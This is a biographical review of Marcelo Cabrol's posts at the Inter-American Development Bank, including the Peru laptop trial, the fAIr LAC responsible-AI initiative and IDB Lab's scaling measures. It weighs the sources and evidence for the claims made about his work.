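# Marcelo Cabrol's career at the Inter-American Development Bank

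## Education and posts before the Social Sector, 1998–2017

Marcelo Cabrol is an Argentine public policy specialist who joined the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB, or the Bank) in 1998 and rose from project specialist to department head. The Bank is based in Washington and lends mainly to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. It forms the IDB Group with two sister institutions, IDB Invest and IDB Lab. According to the IDB, IDB Invest supports private companies and projects directly, while IDB Lab is the Group's innovation and venture capital arm and backs early-stage businesses and new technology. Cabrol has been both a division chief and a department manager. A division chief runs one specialist unit, such as education. A department manager ranks above the chiefs and is responsible for a whole field, such as social policy, or a Bank-wide function, such as communications. The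 Bank's own *Evaluation of the Results of the Realignment* (2014) found that it hired almost all division chiefs through competition but generally appointed its sector managers.

Most of the dates in Cabrol's career come from biographical notes, which vary in quality. OECD's *Marcelo Cabrol, Chief, Education Unit, Inter-American Development Bank*, a 2008 page on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers his early posts. Concordia's *Marcelo Cabrol*, a note by a conference organiser, and a profile by the Global Entrepreneurship Network (GEN) cover the middle years. Long passages in these two are identical, so they probably come from one text and count as a single source. IDB's *Marcelo Cabrol*, the author note on the Bank's blogs, lists his management posts without dates. The weakest source is The Org's *Marcelo Cabrol*, a profile on a website of company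 organisation charts, which gives the month he moved to IDB Lab.

| Dates | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | Social-sector specialist, Regional Department 2 | OECD |
| 2002–2005 | Senior social-sector specialist, Regional Operations Department 1 | OECD |
| 2005–2007 | Adviser to the Executive Vice President | OECD; The Org implies a start in January 2006 |
| 2007–2012 | Chief, Education Division | Concordia and GEN for the dates; IDB for the post |
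| 2012–2017 | Manager, External Relations | GEN for the start; Concordia for the end; IDB for the post |
| August 2017–October 2021 | Manager, Social Sector | Concordia for the start; The Org for the end; IDB for the post |
| From October 2021 | Chief, Scalability, Knowledge and Impact division, IDB Lab | The Org for the date; IDB for the post |

### Degrees

Cabrol earned a bachelor's degree in economics and political science at the Universidad del Salvador in Buenos Aires and a master's in public policy at Georgetown University in Washington. Concordia lists his later doctoral studies in government and public policy at Georgetown as "ABD" ("all but dissertation"), meaning he did not complete the doctorate.

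The English half of the OECD's 2008 page lists a "Ph.D. and Master's degree" from Georgetown. The Spanish half lists the same two degrees but adds "(ABD)", meaning "all but dissertation", which somebody probably dropped in translation. Cabrol's author note in *TICs en Educación* (Cabrol and Severin, 2010) has "PHD-ADB", evidently the same abbreviation with two letters swapped. GEN, the Bank's blog and The Org also have ABD. Since only the English OECD text omits it, it is safest to assume that he has no doctorate.

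### Specialist and adviser, 1998–2007

When Cabrol arrived, the Bank divided its operational staff into regional departments, each covering a group of countries, so specialists in the same subject worked in separate departments. According to the OECD, he worked in the social programmes division of one department as a specialist and then, from 2002, in that of another as a senior specialist.

In 2005 he became adviser to the Executive Vice President. According to GEN, he oversaw the quality and running of projects in the social sectors, state modernisation, science and technology, and microenterprise. The Org says these operations made up a significant portion of what the Bank approved each year, but gives no figure. It also gives January 2006 as the start of the whole series of posts that includes this one. The 2005 date, from the OECD's list, is better because the OECD dated each job separately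 and published the list soon after he left the post.

While Cabrol was in the vice-president's office, the Bank reorganised itself. Its governors agreed in 2006 to a reform called the Realignment, and the Bank carried out much of it from 2007 onwards. The reform abolished the regional departments, gathered the specialists under a single vice-presidency and replaced almost all the managers. According to the IDB evaluation, by the end of 2007, 38 managers had won their posts in competition and the President had appointed another 29 directly; 85 per cent of the appointees came from inside the Bank. Cabrol's move that year from adviser to Chief of the Education Division fits that pattern, though his biographies do not record whether he competed for the post.

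### The Education Division, 2007–2012

The division prepared education loans to governments, paid for studies and advice through grants, and published research. According to a review of secondary education lending by the Bank's evaluation office, IDB (2013), the Bank approved 80 education loans worth $6.6 billion between 1995 and 2012. From 2007 to 2012, almost exactly Cabrol's term, it added $51.4 million in grants for advice and studies (technical cooperation) to support loans and help education ministries modernise.

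The Org credits Cabrol's organisation of the division with doubling the Bank's education portfolio, but its profile gives no starting year or amounts. The evaluators found that education lending grew by an average of 7 per cent a year over 1995–2012, a rate that would increase it by about 40 per cent in five years. Doubling in five years would require growth of about 15 per cent a year. The evaluators also found that the portfolio had grown "especially since 2006", so it could have doubled under Cabrol, though growth had begun before he took over.

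The cause of this growth is less certain than the figure itself, because the whole Bank was growing fast. The Guyanese newspaper Kaieteur News (2012) reported that IDB approvals rose from $6.4 billion in 2006 to $9 billion in 2007 and $11.5 billion in 2012, and that average approvals over the latest five years had nearly doubled from the five years before. An education portfolio that doubled would therefore have done little more than keep pace. A division chief also doesn't decide how much governments borrow for schools. IDB evaluators concluded in 2014 that the Bank's lending still essentially followed what its clients asked for.

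The IDB review found little evidence that the Bank's spending on quality had raised achievement or completion, or made teaching more effective. Projects tended to count the books they delivered, the teachers they trained and the computers they handed out, without establishing who used them or to what effect. The review covers eighteen years, and Cabrol ran the division for about five of them, so it is not an assessment of his work. But the finding about computers concerns the subject he wrote about most directly.

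Cabrol made his case for technology in schools in a February 2010 brief written with Eugenio Severin, an education specialist in the division. They borrowed the idea of "disruptive innovation" from the business scholar Clayton Christensen and defined it as a new solution for people who previously had no option, with an affordable price, adequate quality at the start and room for continuous improvement. They argued that cheap laptops qualified because neither governments nor families in the region could previously have imagined a device for every pupil. Innovations of this kind spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then very fast, so Cabrol and Severin forecast that 30 million Latin American students might have a personal device for learning by 2015, up from just over one million in 2010.

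Cabrol and Severin's forecast was plausible. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty countries in the region gave nearly 10 million laptops to public-school students between 2006 and 2012. That count excludes phones and privately bought machines, which Cabrol and Severin included, and it ends three years before their forecast date, so it doesn't show whether they were right.

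They also argued that governments should give devices first to the poorest children, one in three of whom did not finish ninth grade. They wrote that the central purpose had to be learning, a word they set in capitals, though they agreed that the many other aims cited in the region's laptop plans, from connectivity to competitiveness, were highly relevant too. They said schools must not do more of the same with new equipment. Following the education scholar Michael Fullan, they called for teaching adapted to each pupil, up-to-date data on each pupil to guide that teaching, and teachers who kept learning on the job.

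They had thin evidence that technology improved learning, and they partly acknowledged this in a note describing the effect as real but moderate. Their evidence included a World Bank study from Colombia, apparently the randomised experiment by Felipe Barrera-Osorio and Leigh Linden listed in their references. Economists at the Bank later placed that experiment among studies that typically found no effect on maths or language.

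Those economists were reporting on a much larger test, in which Cabrol's division was directly involved. One Laptop per Child was a programme begun at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to supply cheap, sturdy laptops to children in poor regions. Governments paid close to $200 for each laptop, and Peru was the largest buyer, with some 900,000. The Bank and the Peruvian education ministry set up a randomised trial there, and the Education Division published the first results in July 2010 as *Experimental Assessment of the Program "One Laptop Per Child" in Peru*. The Bank was itself involved in such schemes, having paid for 10,000 of the same laptops in Haiti and supported projects in Paraguay, Colombia and Uruguay.

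For the trial, researchers randomly assigned poor rural primary schools either to receive laptops for every pupil and teacher or to go without, so that later differences between the groups could be attributed to the laptops. The final sample had 319 schools, 209 with laptops and 110 without. The first survey, in November 2009, found no effect on learning, but it came less than three months after most deliveries, too soon for the result to mean much. It also found that only 1.4 per cent of the schools had Internet access. In separate observations at six schools, researchers found some laptops unused in four.

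Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, reported the results after about 15 months. Schools given laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the others, and 82 per cent of their pupils had used one at school in the previous week, against 26 per cent. Maths and language scores did not improve. The estimated effect was 0.003 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread), with a margin of error that rules out a gain much above 0.11. Attendance, homework time and reading habits did not change either, although each laptop held about 200 books. Pupils with laptops did somewhat better on three tests of general mental skills. The economists equated the difference with about five months of normal development, but it fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

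Cabrol had a modest role in the study. The Bank's research department published the final paper, which lists Severin as one of five authors and Cabrol in the acknowledgements as one of some two dozen people who commented.

Cabrol and Severin had said in 2010 that laptops would disappoint wherever schools carried on as before, and Peru looks like such a case. The economists pointed to a lack of software for maths and language and to teachers who had no clear instructions on how to use the machines. But Cabrol and Severin had also made learning the test of technology, and the largest programme in the region failed it. They had not said how big a gain they expected or by when, so any bad result could be blamed on poor execution.

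The division drew the milder conclusion. Its summary of the findings, IDB's *Evaluation of the "Una Laptop por Niño" program in Peru* (2011), said technology was not a "magic and rapid solution" and criticised the program's design for relying on the laptops themselves. By then Severin had finished a framework for planning such projects, set out in *Tecnologías para la Educación (TEd)* (2011). When a columnist asked him in 2012 whether countries should keep buying laptops, he recommended that they continue the programmes and improve them (Stabroek News, *Region's one laptop per child plan has a future*, 2012).

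Later evidence from Peru counts against that advice. Cueto and colleagues followed 531 schools from the original lottery with data up to 2019 and found no gain in test scores, school completion or university enrolment. They could rule out any improvement in second-grade scores above 0.05 standard deviations. Some of the comparison schools received laptops from 2011 onwards, which weakens the comparison, but the findings held for the earlier years too. Teachers in the laptop schools were much more likely to have had training, yet their digital skills were no better. Ordinary training therefore did not meet Cabrol's third condition, that teachers keep learning.

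Technology was one part of the division's work. At the end of his term, Cabrol and the Mexican economist Miguel Székely edited *Educación para la transformación* (*Education for Transformation*), a 387-page volume in Spanish (Cabrol and Székely, 2012). It assessed the quality of schooling in the region and policies that might improve it, with academic achievement, citizenship, dropout and teacher training as the priorities. The chapter on technology, *Teaching with Tecnology* (Severin and Capota, 2012), is more guarded than the 2010 brief. It describes thirty years of isolated attempts to use technology in schools, driven by officials' enthusiasm, the industry's sales offers or public pressure for quick action. Cabrol also wrote for the Bank's education blog in a lighter tone. In one post, he argued about talent and practice using results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds,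 in which only 1 per cent of the participating Latin American students had reached the level of excellence.

Concordia also credits him with "groundbreaking partnerships" with several large American corporations, non-profit organisations and universities in more than 20 countries, but its note names none of them. The 2010 briefs name one partner of the Bank, the Colombian foundation Pies Descalzos, which was testing laptops in four schools.

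### External Relations, 2012–2017

In 2012 Cabrol left education and became manager of External Relations, the office that handled all the Bank's external communications. GEN credits him with "a major modernization" of this work, and The Org with reforming the Bank's institutional identity and communication strategy across 26 countries. Neither profile describes what changed, what it cost or whether more people took notice of the Bank afterwards. The claim may well be true, but the only evidence for it is in biographical notes.

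According to the same notes, Cabrol created Demand Solutions, a series of events about innovation. The first took place at the Bank's headquarters over two days in November 2013. The IDB organised it with the United States Agency for International Development and the Blum Centers, which work on poverty at two campuses of the University of California. Inventors and entrepreneurs presented their work to more than 400 people. One presenter was Jorge Odón, an Argentine car mechanic who had devised a simple tool to ease obstructed births.

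In an article before the second edition, Cabrol (2014) explained the reasoning behind the event, which he called an open-door laboratory. Latin America had cut poverty and infant mortality, but it remained the most unequal region in the world and faced new problems of crime, fast-growing cities and environmental damage. He wrote that addressing these problems required a culture of innovation. The Bank saw no single way to strengthen one, but it could connect inventors with investors, mentors and public institutions so that useful ideas could get funding and spread beyond where they started.

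The second edition, on 2 December 2014, consisted of talks by 15 speakers followed by a "Venture Night", according to *Demand Solutions 2014 Venture Night Awards*, the document by which the IDB accepted prize money from sponsors. The organisers had picked 16 start-ups from Latin America and the Caribbean in a regional contest. Each pitched its product to a panel of entrepreneurs, investors and representatives of start-up accelerators, who commented and chose the winners. One company tracked cattle and detected signs of trouble in the herd, and another treated water with worms. MasterCard put $15,000 towards the award for the most innovative start-up, and PepsiCo paid $5,000 for a prize in nutrition, healthy living, water and agriculture. The document set no target for what the winners should achieve afterwards.

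It also names Federico Basañes, manager of the Bank's Knowledge and Learning Sector, as the event leader for Demand Solutions, while Cabrol's office was responsible for the award ceremony and for reporting to the donors. LatAm Startups' *Alejandra Luzardo*, a biography of another participant, presents her as co-founder and content curator of the series. Cabrol may have led the creation of Demand Solutions as the manager in charge, but these sources do not support describing him as its sole inventor.

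One edition of the series was part of the Obama administration's Global Entrepreneurship Summit at Stanford University, where eight entrepreneurs from the region showed their projects, according to the IDB's announcement, *Entrepreneurs from Latin America and the Caribbean showcase their projects*. The eighth edition opened the Bank's Annual Meeting in Asunción, Paraguay, and the IDB gave most of the programme to 17 women entrepreneurs.

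Cabrol continued to work on education while in External Relations, where he coordinated *Escalando la nueva educación* (Rivas and Székely, 2014), a collection of ten innovations in Latin American schooling that also described nine trends in educational innovation outside the state. In August 2017 he returned to social policy full time, as manager of the department that included his old division.

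## Manager of the Social Sector and the start of fAIr LAC, 2017–2021

As manager of the Social Sector, Cabrol oversaw the Bank's work on education, health, social protection, labour markets, and gender and diversity. According to Concordia, the department helped governments design policies to reduce poverty and improve public services. Ferdinando Regalía, who had headed the social protection and health division since 2010, succeeded Cabrol as manager on 16 October 2021.

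The Org credits Cabrol with "historic funding approvals" for social programmes in these years but gives no figures. The Covid-19 pandemic began in his third year, and governments across the region needed money for hospitals and cash transfers. A record total would reflect the emergency at least as much as his management. The IDB's *Ferdinando Regalía* credits Regalía with overseeing the Bank's support for the pandemic response in health and social protection.

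The department worked on data before it turned to AI. A 2024 IDB project document dates the Social Sector's digital agenda to about 2018. In August 2018 the Bank approved a grant project, *Interoperability of Public Platforms to Provide more Efficient and Better Social Services*. Interoperability means that separate computer systems, such as those of a hospital and a welfare office, can exchange and use data. The project was to produce a method, a small working trial and an account of the lessons. AI later depended on the same groundwork, since a model that predicts which pupils will drop out needs records that schools and ministries often keep separately.

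The department also came to the subject through its work on automation. In 2018 its labour economists Bosch, Pagés and Ripani produced *El futuro del trabajo en América Latina y el Caribe*, a series of notes on the future of work, which Cabrol introduced in an audio recording. In a post on the Bank's blog, he argued that the more technology can do, the more "human-centric" people are free to become. Machines would take over repetitive and dangerous tasks, and people would turn to work that relies on empathy, cooperation and trust. He accepted that this could be a disaster for workers who lost their jobs and found no others, but expected humanity as a whole to gain in the long run.

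Cabrol's narrower, practical proposal was for governments to issue qualifications on a blockchain, a shared digital record that is very hard to alter, so that workers could carry proof of their skills between employers and countries. He called this a "quick win" and pointed to Malta, which was using Blockcerts, an open standard from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Learning Machine. The system could help a nurse whose new country does not recognise her diploma, but it can't show that her course was good or help someone who has no qualification. Cabrol also described young "digital natives" as lifelong learners by default, though the Peruvian laptop trial, which his old division had helped to run, provided little evidence for this.

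### The grant and the launch

AI became a formal project of the department on 24 April 2019, the date of the decision on technical cooperation RG-T3450 according to *Fair LAC*, an entry in Early Warning System, a public database of development-bank projects. The $0.53 million grant was meant to give the Bank, "starting with the Department of the Social Sector", the analytic and practical skills to support ethical and widespread use of AI in social services. The Bank works in 26 borrowing countries, so the grant came to about $20,000 for each. That could pay for studies, advice and a few experiments, but not for new computer systems in ministries. The Bank put the project in category C, its lowest class of environmental and social risk. The rating fits a grant for advice but gives little indication of the risks of the systems that governments might later build.

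The project was already called fAIr LAC, which combines "fair", "AI" and the abbreviation for Latin America and the Caribbean. The Bank and IDB Lab launched it publicly in late 2019, according to IDB Lab's *Ethical artificial intelligence starting point and not aspiration*. Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* that the IDB designed the initiative with C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology and public policy, and with advice from a group of regional experts. Their report surveys AI in 12 countries, and Cabrol signed its foreword.

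The Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica was another partner. *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative*, an account of the launch that Dutra-Borges de Almeida wrote for the company, also names Microsoft, Google and IDRC, Canada's development research agency. The local partners included Facebook, the Uruguayan government's digital agency AGESIC and the Mexican university Tecnológico de Monterrey. fAIr LAC's *Who we are* lists Google, Microsoft and Telefónica as donors of money, technical resources and contacts. These companies knew the technology well, but they also had a commercial interest in how governments bought and regulated it.

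### The technical note of January 2020

Cabrol set out the plan in a technical note written with Natalia González Alarcón, Cristina Pombo and Roberto Sánchez Ávalos, *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*. The Spanish title describes the adoption of AI as "ethical and responsible", while the IDB's English edition, *fAIr LAC* (2020), uses "responsible and widespread", which is closer to the content. The four wanted governments to use more AI and feared that the region would otherwise fall further behind. They cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy, of which Latin America would capture only 5.4 per cent on current trends.

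Cabrol and colleagues used the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is a computer system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, to meet goals set by people. Its degree of autonomy can vary. The definition covers older programs that follow rules written by experts and newer machine-learning programs, which learn patterns from data. Cabrol and colleagues concentrated on systems that make decisions about social services or inform the people who make them. These include a program that ranks families for a cash transfer, even if an official signs every award. In practice they gave most attention to machine learning.

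The OECD had also adopted ethical principles for AI in May 2019, and six countries in the region had endorsed them: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru. The principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Cabrol and his co-authors saw little sign that governments were applying them. They worked on the problems agencies face in applying such principles, and did not write new ones. With help from specialists from the region, they sorted these problems into eight groups.

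| Type of risk | Examples given by Cabrol and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Digital capacity | Agencies keep fragmented records and have little or no data on poor rural areas |
| Policy design | Officials start from the technology and not from a social problem |
| Infrastructure and security | In 2016 a human error left records on some 94 million Mexican voters online without a password |
| Data | Amazon's experimental hiring software learned from ten years of past decisions and favoured men |
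| Technical development | Developers test a model on the data it learned from, so it looks more accurate than it is |
| Use | A system makes systematic errors about one group, or its use burdens that group unfairly |
| Accountability | A patient dies after software puts others ahead in the emergency queue, and the law doesn't settle who is responsible |
| Effects on society | Jobs disappear, officials ignore or misuse the software's advice, and a few organisations control the data |

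The most useful distinction in the list is between biased results and unequal effects. A program can pass a statistical test of fairness and still harm already disadvantaged people. The four gave the example of software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Even if the software passes such a test, it may keep one group in a worse position over many decisions.

They also explained that there is no single test of fairness. Demographic parity requires a program to give each group a favourable result at the same rate. Equality of opportunity requires it to treat equally qualified people alike, whatever their group. Suppose that 100 pupils from each of two regions apply for 30 scholarships, and that 40 from the first region and 20 from the second qualify. Under demographic parity, each region gets 15 scholarships, so a qualified pupil's chance is 37.5 per cent in the first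 and 75 per cent in the second. Under equality of opportunity, every qualified pupil has the same chance, so 20 scholarships go to the first region and 10 to the second. Cabrol and his co-authors concluded that each society had to debate which definition it wanted for each use. That is reasonable, but it left the hardest decision to the agencies they had described as short of expertise.

Their plan had three lines of work. The first was a network of experts, officials, companies and civil society groups, with a public observatory to record how the region was using AI. The second was training, supported by pilot projects and practical guides. The third was quality control, which would progress from guidelines and company self-assessment to technical standards, independent certification and finally law. They favoured starting with self-regulation because industry moved faster than governments,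 but conceded that companies' incentives can conflict with the general welfare. Self-regulation would therefore also need official standards and rules, though the note set no date for any of them.

In the note's introduction, the four warned that mass technology must not become the solution for the poor while personal attention remains a privilege of the rich. None of their proposed checks would detect such a divide, because a fairness test compares only the people a system handles, and wealthy families who pay for a private doctor or tutor never enter its data. The warning is also in tension with the April 2019 grant, whose title promised "efficient and individualized" social services, since software can tailor a lesson or a benefit to one person without any human attention.

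The note described every existing AI application as narrow, meaning specialised in a single task, and reported that most experts thought general AI was many years away or would never arrive. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model could write software, prove long-open mathematical conjectures and work for hours on its own.

### Pilots and ethics tools

The first pilot began in the Mexican state of Jalisco, with IDB Lab, and used AI to detect diabetic retinopathy early. Dutra-Borges de Almeida described this damage to the retina as the leading cause of blindness in Mexico. Many patients are never examined for it. According to *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, 64 million people in Latin America have a diagnosis of diabetes and 35 per cent of them have never seen an ophthalmologist.

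Software of this kind usually learns from photographs of the retina that specialists have already marked as healthy or diseased. Developers adjust the model until its output matches the specialists' labels, then test it on photographs they held back. A clinic then photographs a patient's eye, and if the software flags signs of disease, staff refer the patient to an ophthalmologist.

Cabrol and colleagues planned three checks for pilot projects. In the first, the Bank's social specialists and outside experts would ask whether AI was necessary and proportionate. They would consider the risk to people's rights, how many people the system might affect and how vulnerable those people were. For eye screening in Jalisco, they would also have to ask whether local hospitals could treat the patients the software identified.

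The next check concerned data: who could see the photographs, how the clinic protected them and whether its records could pass safely to a hospital. The last check was for fairness between groups. If the software were right for 95 per cent of city patients, who made up nine-tenths of the total, but for only 65 per cent of rural patients, its overall accuracy would still be 92 per cent. The gap would show only if results were reported separately for each group. The four also wanted a team to keep checking any model after its introduction, since it may become less accurate as conditions change.

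Dutra-Borges de Almeida wrote when the pilot had just begun and did not report the number of patients or an accuracy rate. The pilot is therefore evidence of what fAIr LAC meant to do, but not that its checks made a medical system safer. By May 2020 the initiative was supporting projects in education, health, social protection, migration and labour markets. Funding for such work remained small. The Bank's page for *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative*, a $150,000 follow-up, gives its approval date as April 2023, eighteen months after Cabrol left the department.

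fAIr LAC turned its checks into written tools, including a set of five called "fAIr LAC in a box" that covers every phase of a project. One of the five lets developers assess the ethical risks of their own system from the start. The IDB also published a guide to ethical assessment for start-ups, and used the original grant to commission a manual for public officials. The manual, Hermosilla's *Responsible use of AI for public policy*, is meant to help them plan, carry out and monitor AI projects. Self-assessment can make a team consider a problem it had overlooked. But the team is judging its own work, and a ministry that badly wants a system can answer the questions generously. The independent certifiers proposed in 2020 would have been a stronger safeguard.

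### The national hubs

fAIr LAC also set up hubs, local alliances of government bodies, companies and universities that were to adapt the regional plan and run pilots. The 2020 note counted three as of December 2019: Jalisco, Uruguay and Costa Rica. They were to serve as models for North America, the Southern Cone and Central America.

The count was premature. CINDE's *Costa Rica will promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2021), an announcement by the country's investment promotion agency, dates the Costa Rican launch to 29 September 2021 and calls the hub the fourth, after Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay. Costa Rica may have agreed to take part in 2019, but the public launch came almost two years later, less than three weeks before Cabrol's time as manager ended.

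The Costa Rican hub brought together the science and education ministries, the social security fund, several academic institutions, Microsoft and Intel. It planned a network of experts, tools to reduce ethical risks and a public campaign about AI. Speakers at the launch described a more commercial purpose than the technical note had. President Carlos Alvarado expected the hub to help technology firms, attract foreign investment and create good jobs for young people. Cabrol and his co-authors had written that creating economic value was praiseworthy, but spreading wealth was more so. CINDE took part as a representative of civil society, although its job is to bring foreign companies to Costa Rica. A hub with these members was well placed to promote AI, but less likely to advise a government against buying it.

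Participants wrote most of the early accounts of fAIr LAC. Telefónica was a donor, CINDE belonged to a hub, and the Bank published the note, the tools and the 12-country report. These accounts are good sources for dates, partners and intentions, but a weak basis for judging results. Access Now (2024), a digital-rights organisation, later covered fAIr LAC in a regional report on AI policy as one of three governance projects, alongside those of a university and the United Nations, which shows that the initiative had become a recognised part of the field. A proper test of its results would be whether a government had changed or abandoned an AI system because of fAIr LAC's advice, and none of the early accounts describes such a case.

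### Cabrol, Pombo and the claim to leadership

Cabrol headed the department where fAIr LAC began, but saying he led the Bank's AI work would overstate his role. Cristina Pombo has the better claim to have run the initiative. She was principal adviser in the Social Sector, where she advised Cabrol and his division chiefs, and head of its digital and data group. Big Data Forum's *Cristina Pombo Rivera* says she "spearheads" fAIr LAC, but it is a biographical note written for an event and deserves the same caution as the notes about Cabrol.

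The author lists support it. The Spanish edition of the 2020 note lists its four authors alphabetically, so Cabrol's place at the front doesn't indicate his role. The Bank's catalogue entry for the English edition, Pombo, Cabrol and colleagues (2020), *fAIr LAC*, lists Pombo first and the others alphabetically, probably because she did the most work or directed it.

Cabrol still did more than approve the initiative as a manager. He returned to the subject in *¿Quién le teme a la inteligencia?* (*Who's Afraid of Intelligence?*; Cabrol and Sánchez Ávalos, 2021), a book for the Bank on the possibilities and risks of AI in the digital state. Pombo was not a co-author. Iván Duque, then president of Colombia, wrote the foreword. As department manager, Cabrol could also give the initiative staff time and standing that an adviser could not. At the big public occasions, however, the Bank's presidents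 spoke for the initiative or appeared in the photographs, Luis Alberto Moreno at the launch and Mauricio Claver-Carone in Costa Rica.

Other parts of the Bank were also working on AI. In July 2018, nine months before the first fAIr LAC grant, the Bank's trade and integration institute in Buenos Aires published *Planet Algorithm*, in which more than 40 experts examined AI's risks and opportunities for trade, industry and jobs. IDB Lab was a partner in fAIr LAC from the launch. The common AI framework that the IDB Group drew up in 2025, under the leadership of Fernando Vargas and Arturo Muente Kunigami, lists both Cabrol and Pombo among the contributors.

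## IDB Lab and later AI work, from October 2021

In October 2021, Cabrol moved to IDB Lab to head its Scalability, Knowledge and Impact division, and Ferdinando Regalía took over the Social Sector. Regalía had joined the Bank in 2000, in the regional department where Cabrol was then a specialist.

Neither The Org's profile of Cabrol nor the IDB's page on Regalía gives a reason for the change. The move from department manager to division chief was a step down by title, but the two titles may not be exactly comparable because IDB Lab has its own donors and governing committee.

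### Measuring whether projects grow

IDB Lab funds small experiments that it hopes others will expand. Its financing usually ranges from $150,000 to $2 million, compared with $10 million to $100 million for a Bank loan, so an experiment matters to the region only if a company, a government or another part of the IDB Group takes it further. Cabrol's new division tracked whether that happened.

IDB Lab had long been bad at scaling its projects, as Nawar and Navajas recount in *Mainstreaming Scaling* (2025). Their account is fairly frank, although Navajas works at IDB Lab. For its first two decades, when it was called the Multilateral Investment Fund, it had no definition of scale and no way to measure it. It paid for impact evaluations, some of them randomised like the laptop trial in Peru, but gave them up. Some cost more than the projects they assessed, and staff often had to change projects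 that were supposed to stay the same during an experiment. The findings also did not persuade ministries or the Bank to take over the projects.

In 2017 the fund finally asked its partners about the projects that had closed the year before, and found that only 17 per cent had scaled. A restructuring in 2016 and 2017 cut the staff from 190 to 95, with the heaviest losses in evaluation, knowledge and communications. In their next agreement, worth $300 million, the donors made scale a priority for the first time. IDB Lab set up the division to rebuild some of the lost capacity, update its measuring tools and report to the donors.

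In 2021, the year Cabrol arrived, the Bank's evaluation office reported that IDB Lab still gave too little attention to learning from its projects. The office asked IDB Lab to define scaling clearly, develop a way to measure it and document evidence of how it happened, all within two years. IDB Lab commissioned an outside study, which Guerrero and Rivera (2023) published as *Scaling Innovations in Development*.

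Guerrero and Rivera defined scaling up as a systematic process with lasting effects on "a large and increasing proportion of the relevant need". Scale therefore depends on the share of need met. A service with 50,000 users has scaled in a small country where 100,000 people need it, but hardly in one where 20 million do. Guerrero and Rivera also distinguished scaling, in which an organisation's income rises much faster than its costs, from growth, in which the two rise at similar rates. A software company may scale in this financial sense while reaching very few of the people in need.

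They described three routes to scale: an organisation can expand, others can copy its model, or several can work towards a common goal. Their best example of copying comes from Paraguay, where artists used radio programmes and other methods to persuade rural households to pay for their water. Non-payment fell from 50 per cent to 2 per cent in less than a year, and the national sanitation service adopted the method for every locality with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants.

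The study covered 39 projects active between 2017 and 2021 and drew on almost a hundred interviews. Guerrero and Rivera chose 32 of the projects at random and added seven that had come up in interviews as interesting cases.

IDB Lab's slides from February 2023 put the share of projects that scaled at 56 per cent, which matches the 22 successes that Guerrero and Rivera counted among the 39. But Guerrero and Rivera's text gives 47 per cent, and Nawar and Navajas repeat it. No whole number of projects out of 39 comes to 47 per cent, but 15 out of 32 does, and that is what remains without the seven added projects if all seven had scaled. This is the most likely explanation, because Nawar and Navajas acknowledge that the study oversampled projects already known to have scaled massively, though they do not give the explanation themselves. If it is right, 56 per cent describes the sample and 47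 per cent is the better estimate for IDB Lab's projects in general. That estimate is still rough, because with only 32 projects the true share could be anywhere from about 31 to 64 per cent.

Funding and experience seemed to help projects scale. Of those that did, 59 per cent had received more than $1 million, and almost 65 per cent had partners who had worked with IDB Lab before. Guerrero and Rivera also thought well of iDelta, the score IDB Lab gives a project's design at the start. They noted that 71 per cent of the successful projects had scored above five, though this is weak evidence unless the unsuccessful ones scored lower.

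They explained more convincingly what holds projects back. IDB Lab's financing stopped at about $1.5 million and IDB Invest's started at $10 million, so a company that had outgrown IDB Lab was often too small for IDB Invest.

In IDB Lab's annual survey, the share of closing projects that had scaled rose more steadily, from 22 per cent in 2018 to 32 per cent in 2021 and 48 per cent in 2023, well above the target of 30 per cent. But the partners report their own results, and Guerrero and Rivera found that they tended to claim success without solid evidence. IDB Lab began validating the answers only in 2021, so the earlier figures are also hard to compare with the later ones.

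Cabrol's part in this is unclear. Most of the projects that closed in 2023 would have begun before he arrived, so the rise can't be attributed to him. The new measuring system is more likely to be the work of his division. In 2023 IDB Lab adopted a common concept of scaling and rewrote the questions it asks about every project twice a year, and it planned to revisit a sample of projects two years after they closed. But Guerrero and Rivera named Navajas and Nawar as the study's coordinators and did not include Cabrol in their acknowledgements. Nawar and Navajas thanked him and five of his colleagues in 2025 but did not describe his contribution.

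### fAIr LAC after the Social Sector

Cabrol remained involved in fAIr LAC after his move, since IDB Lab had been a partner from the start and handled the initiative's work with companies. Carrasco, Rosales and Turiso (2023) described that work in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence as a Starting Point and Not as an Aspiration*. In 2020 IDB Lab began developing fAIr LAC 3S, a self-assessment for start-ups that covers the AI product, the system around it and its effects on society. It later helped to create fAIr Venture, which investors use to check companies for AI risks before investing. A founder who ignores a questionnaire may take more notice when an investor asks the questions, because funding is at stake. IDB Lab also used the 3S method when deciding which projects to finance.

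In November 2023 the Bank and IDB Lab presented an expanded phase, fAIr LAC+, at the annual meeting of the region's e-government leaders. IDB (2023) called it a one-stop shop for countries that wanted to use AI responsibly. It offered help with regulation, skills, and developing and adopting the technology. It also promised a network of AI research centres and "sandboxes", controlled trials in which governments can test a rule or system before applying it widely. The original initiative had begun with social services, but the new phase covered nearly all government uses of AI. The Bank's announcement did not mention Cabrol.

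The next large project was a three-year programme on responsible AI for companies (RG-T4463). IDB Lab outlined it in *RAI for Growth in LAC*, a design-stage summary from early 2024. IDB Lab's partner was Adigital, a Spanish association of more than 550 digital companies. They aimed to reach over 250 start-ups and fast-growing young firms, and 1,000 other small businesses, that used AI where mistakes could do serious harm. The companies would get training and help managing risk, and outside specialists could add impact assessments and audits.

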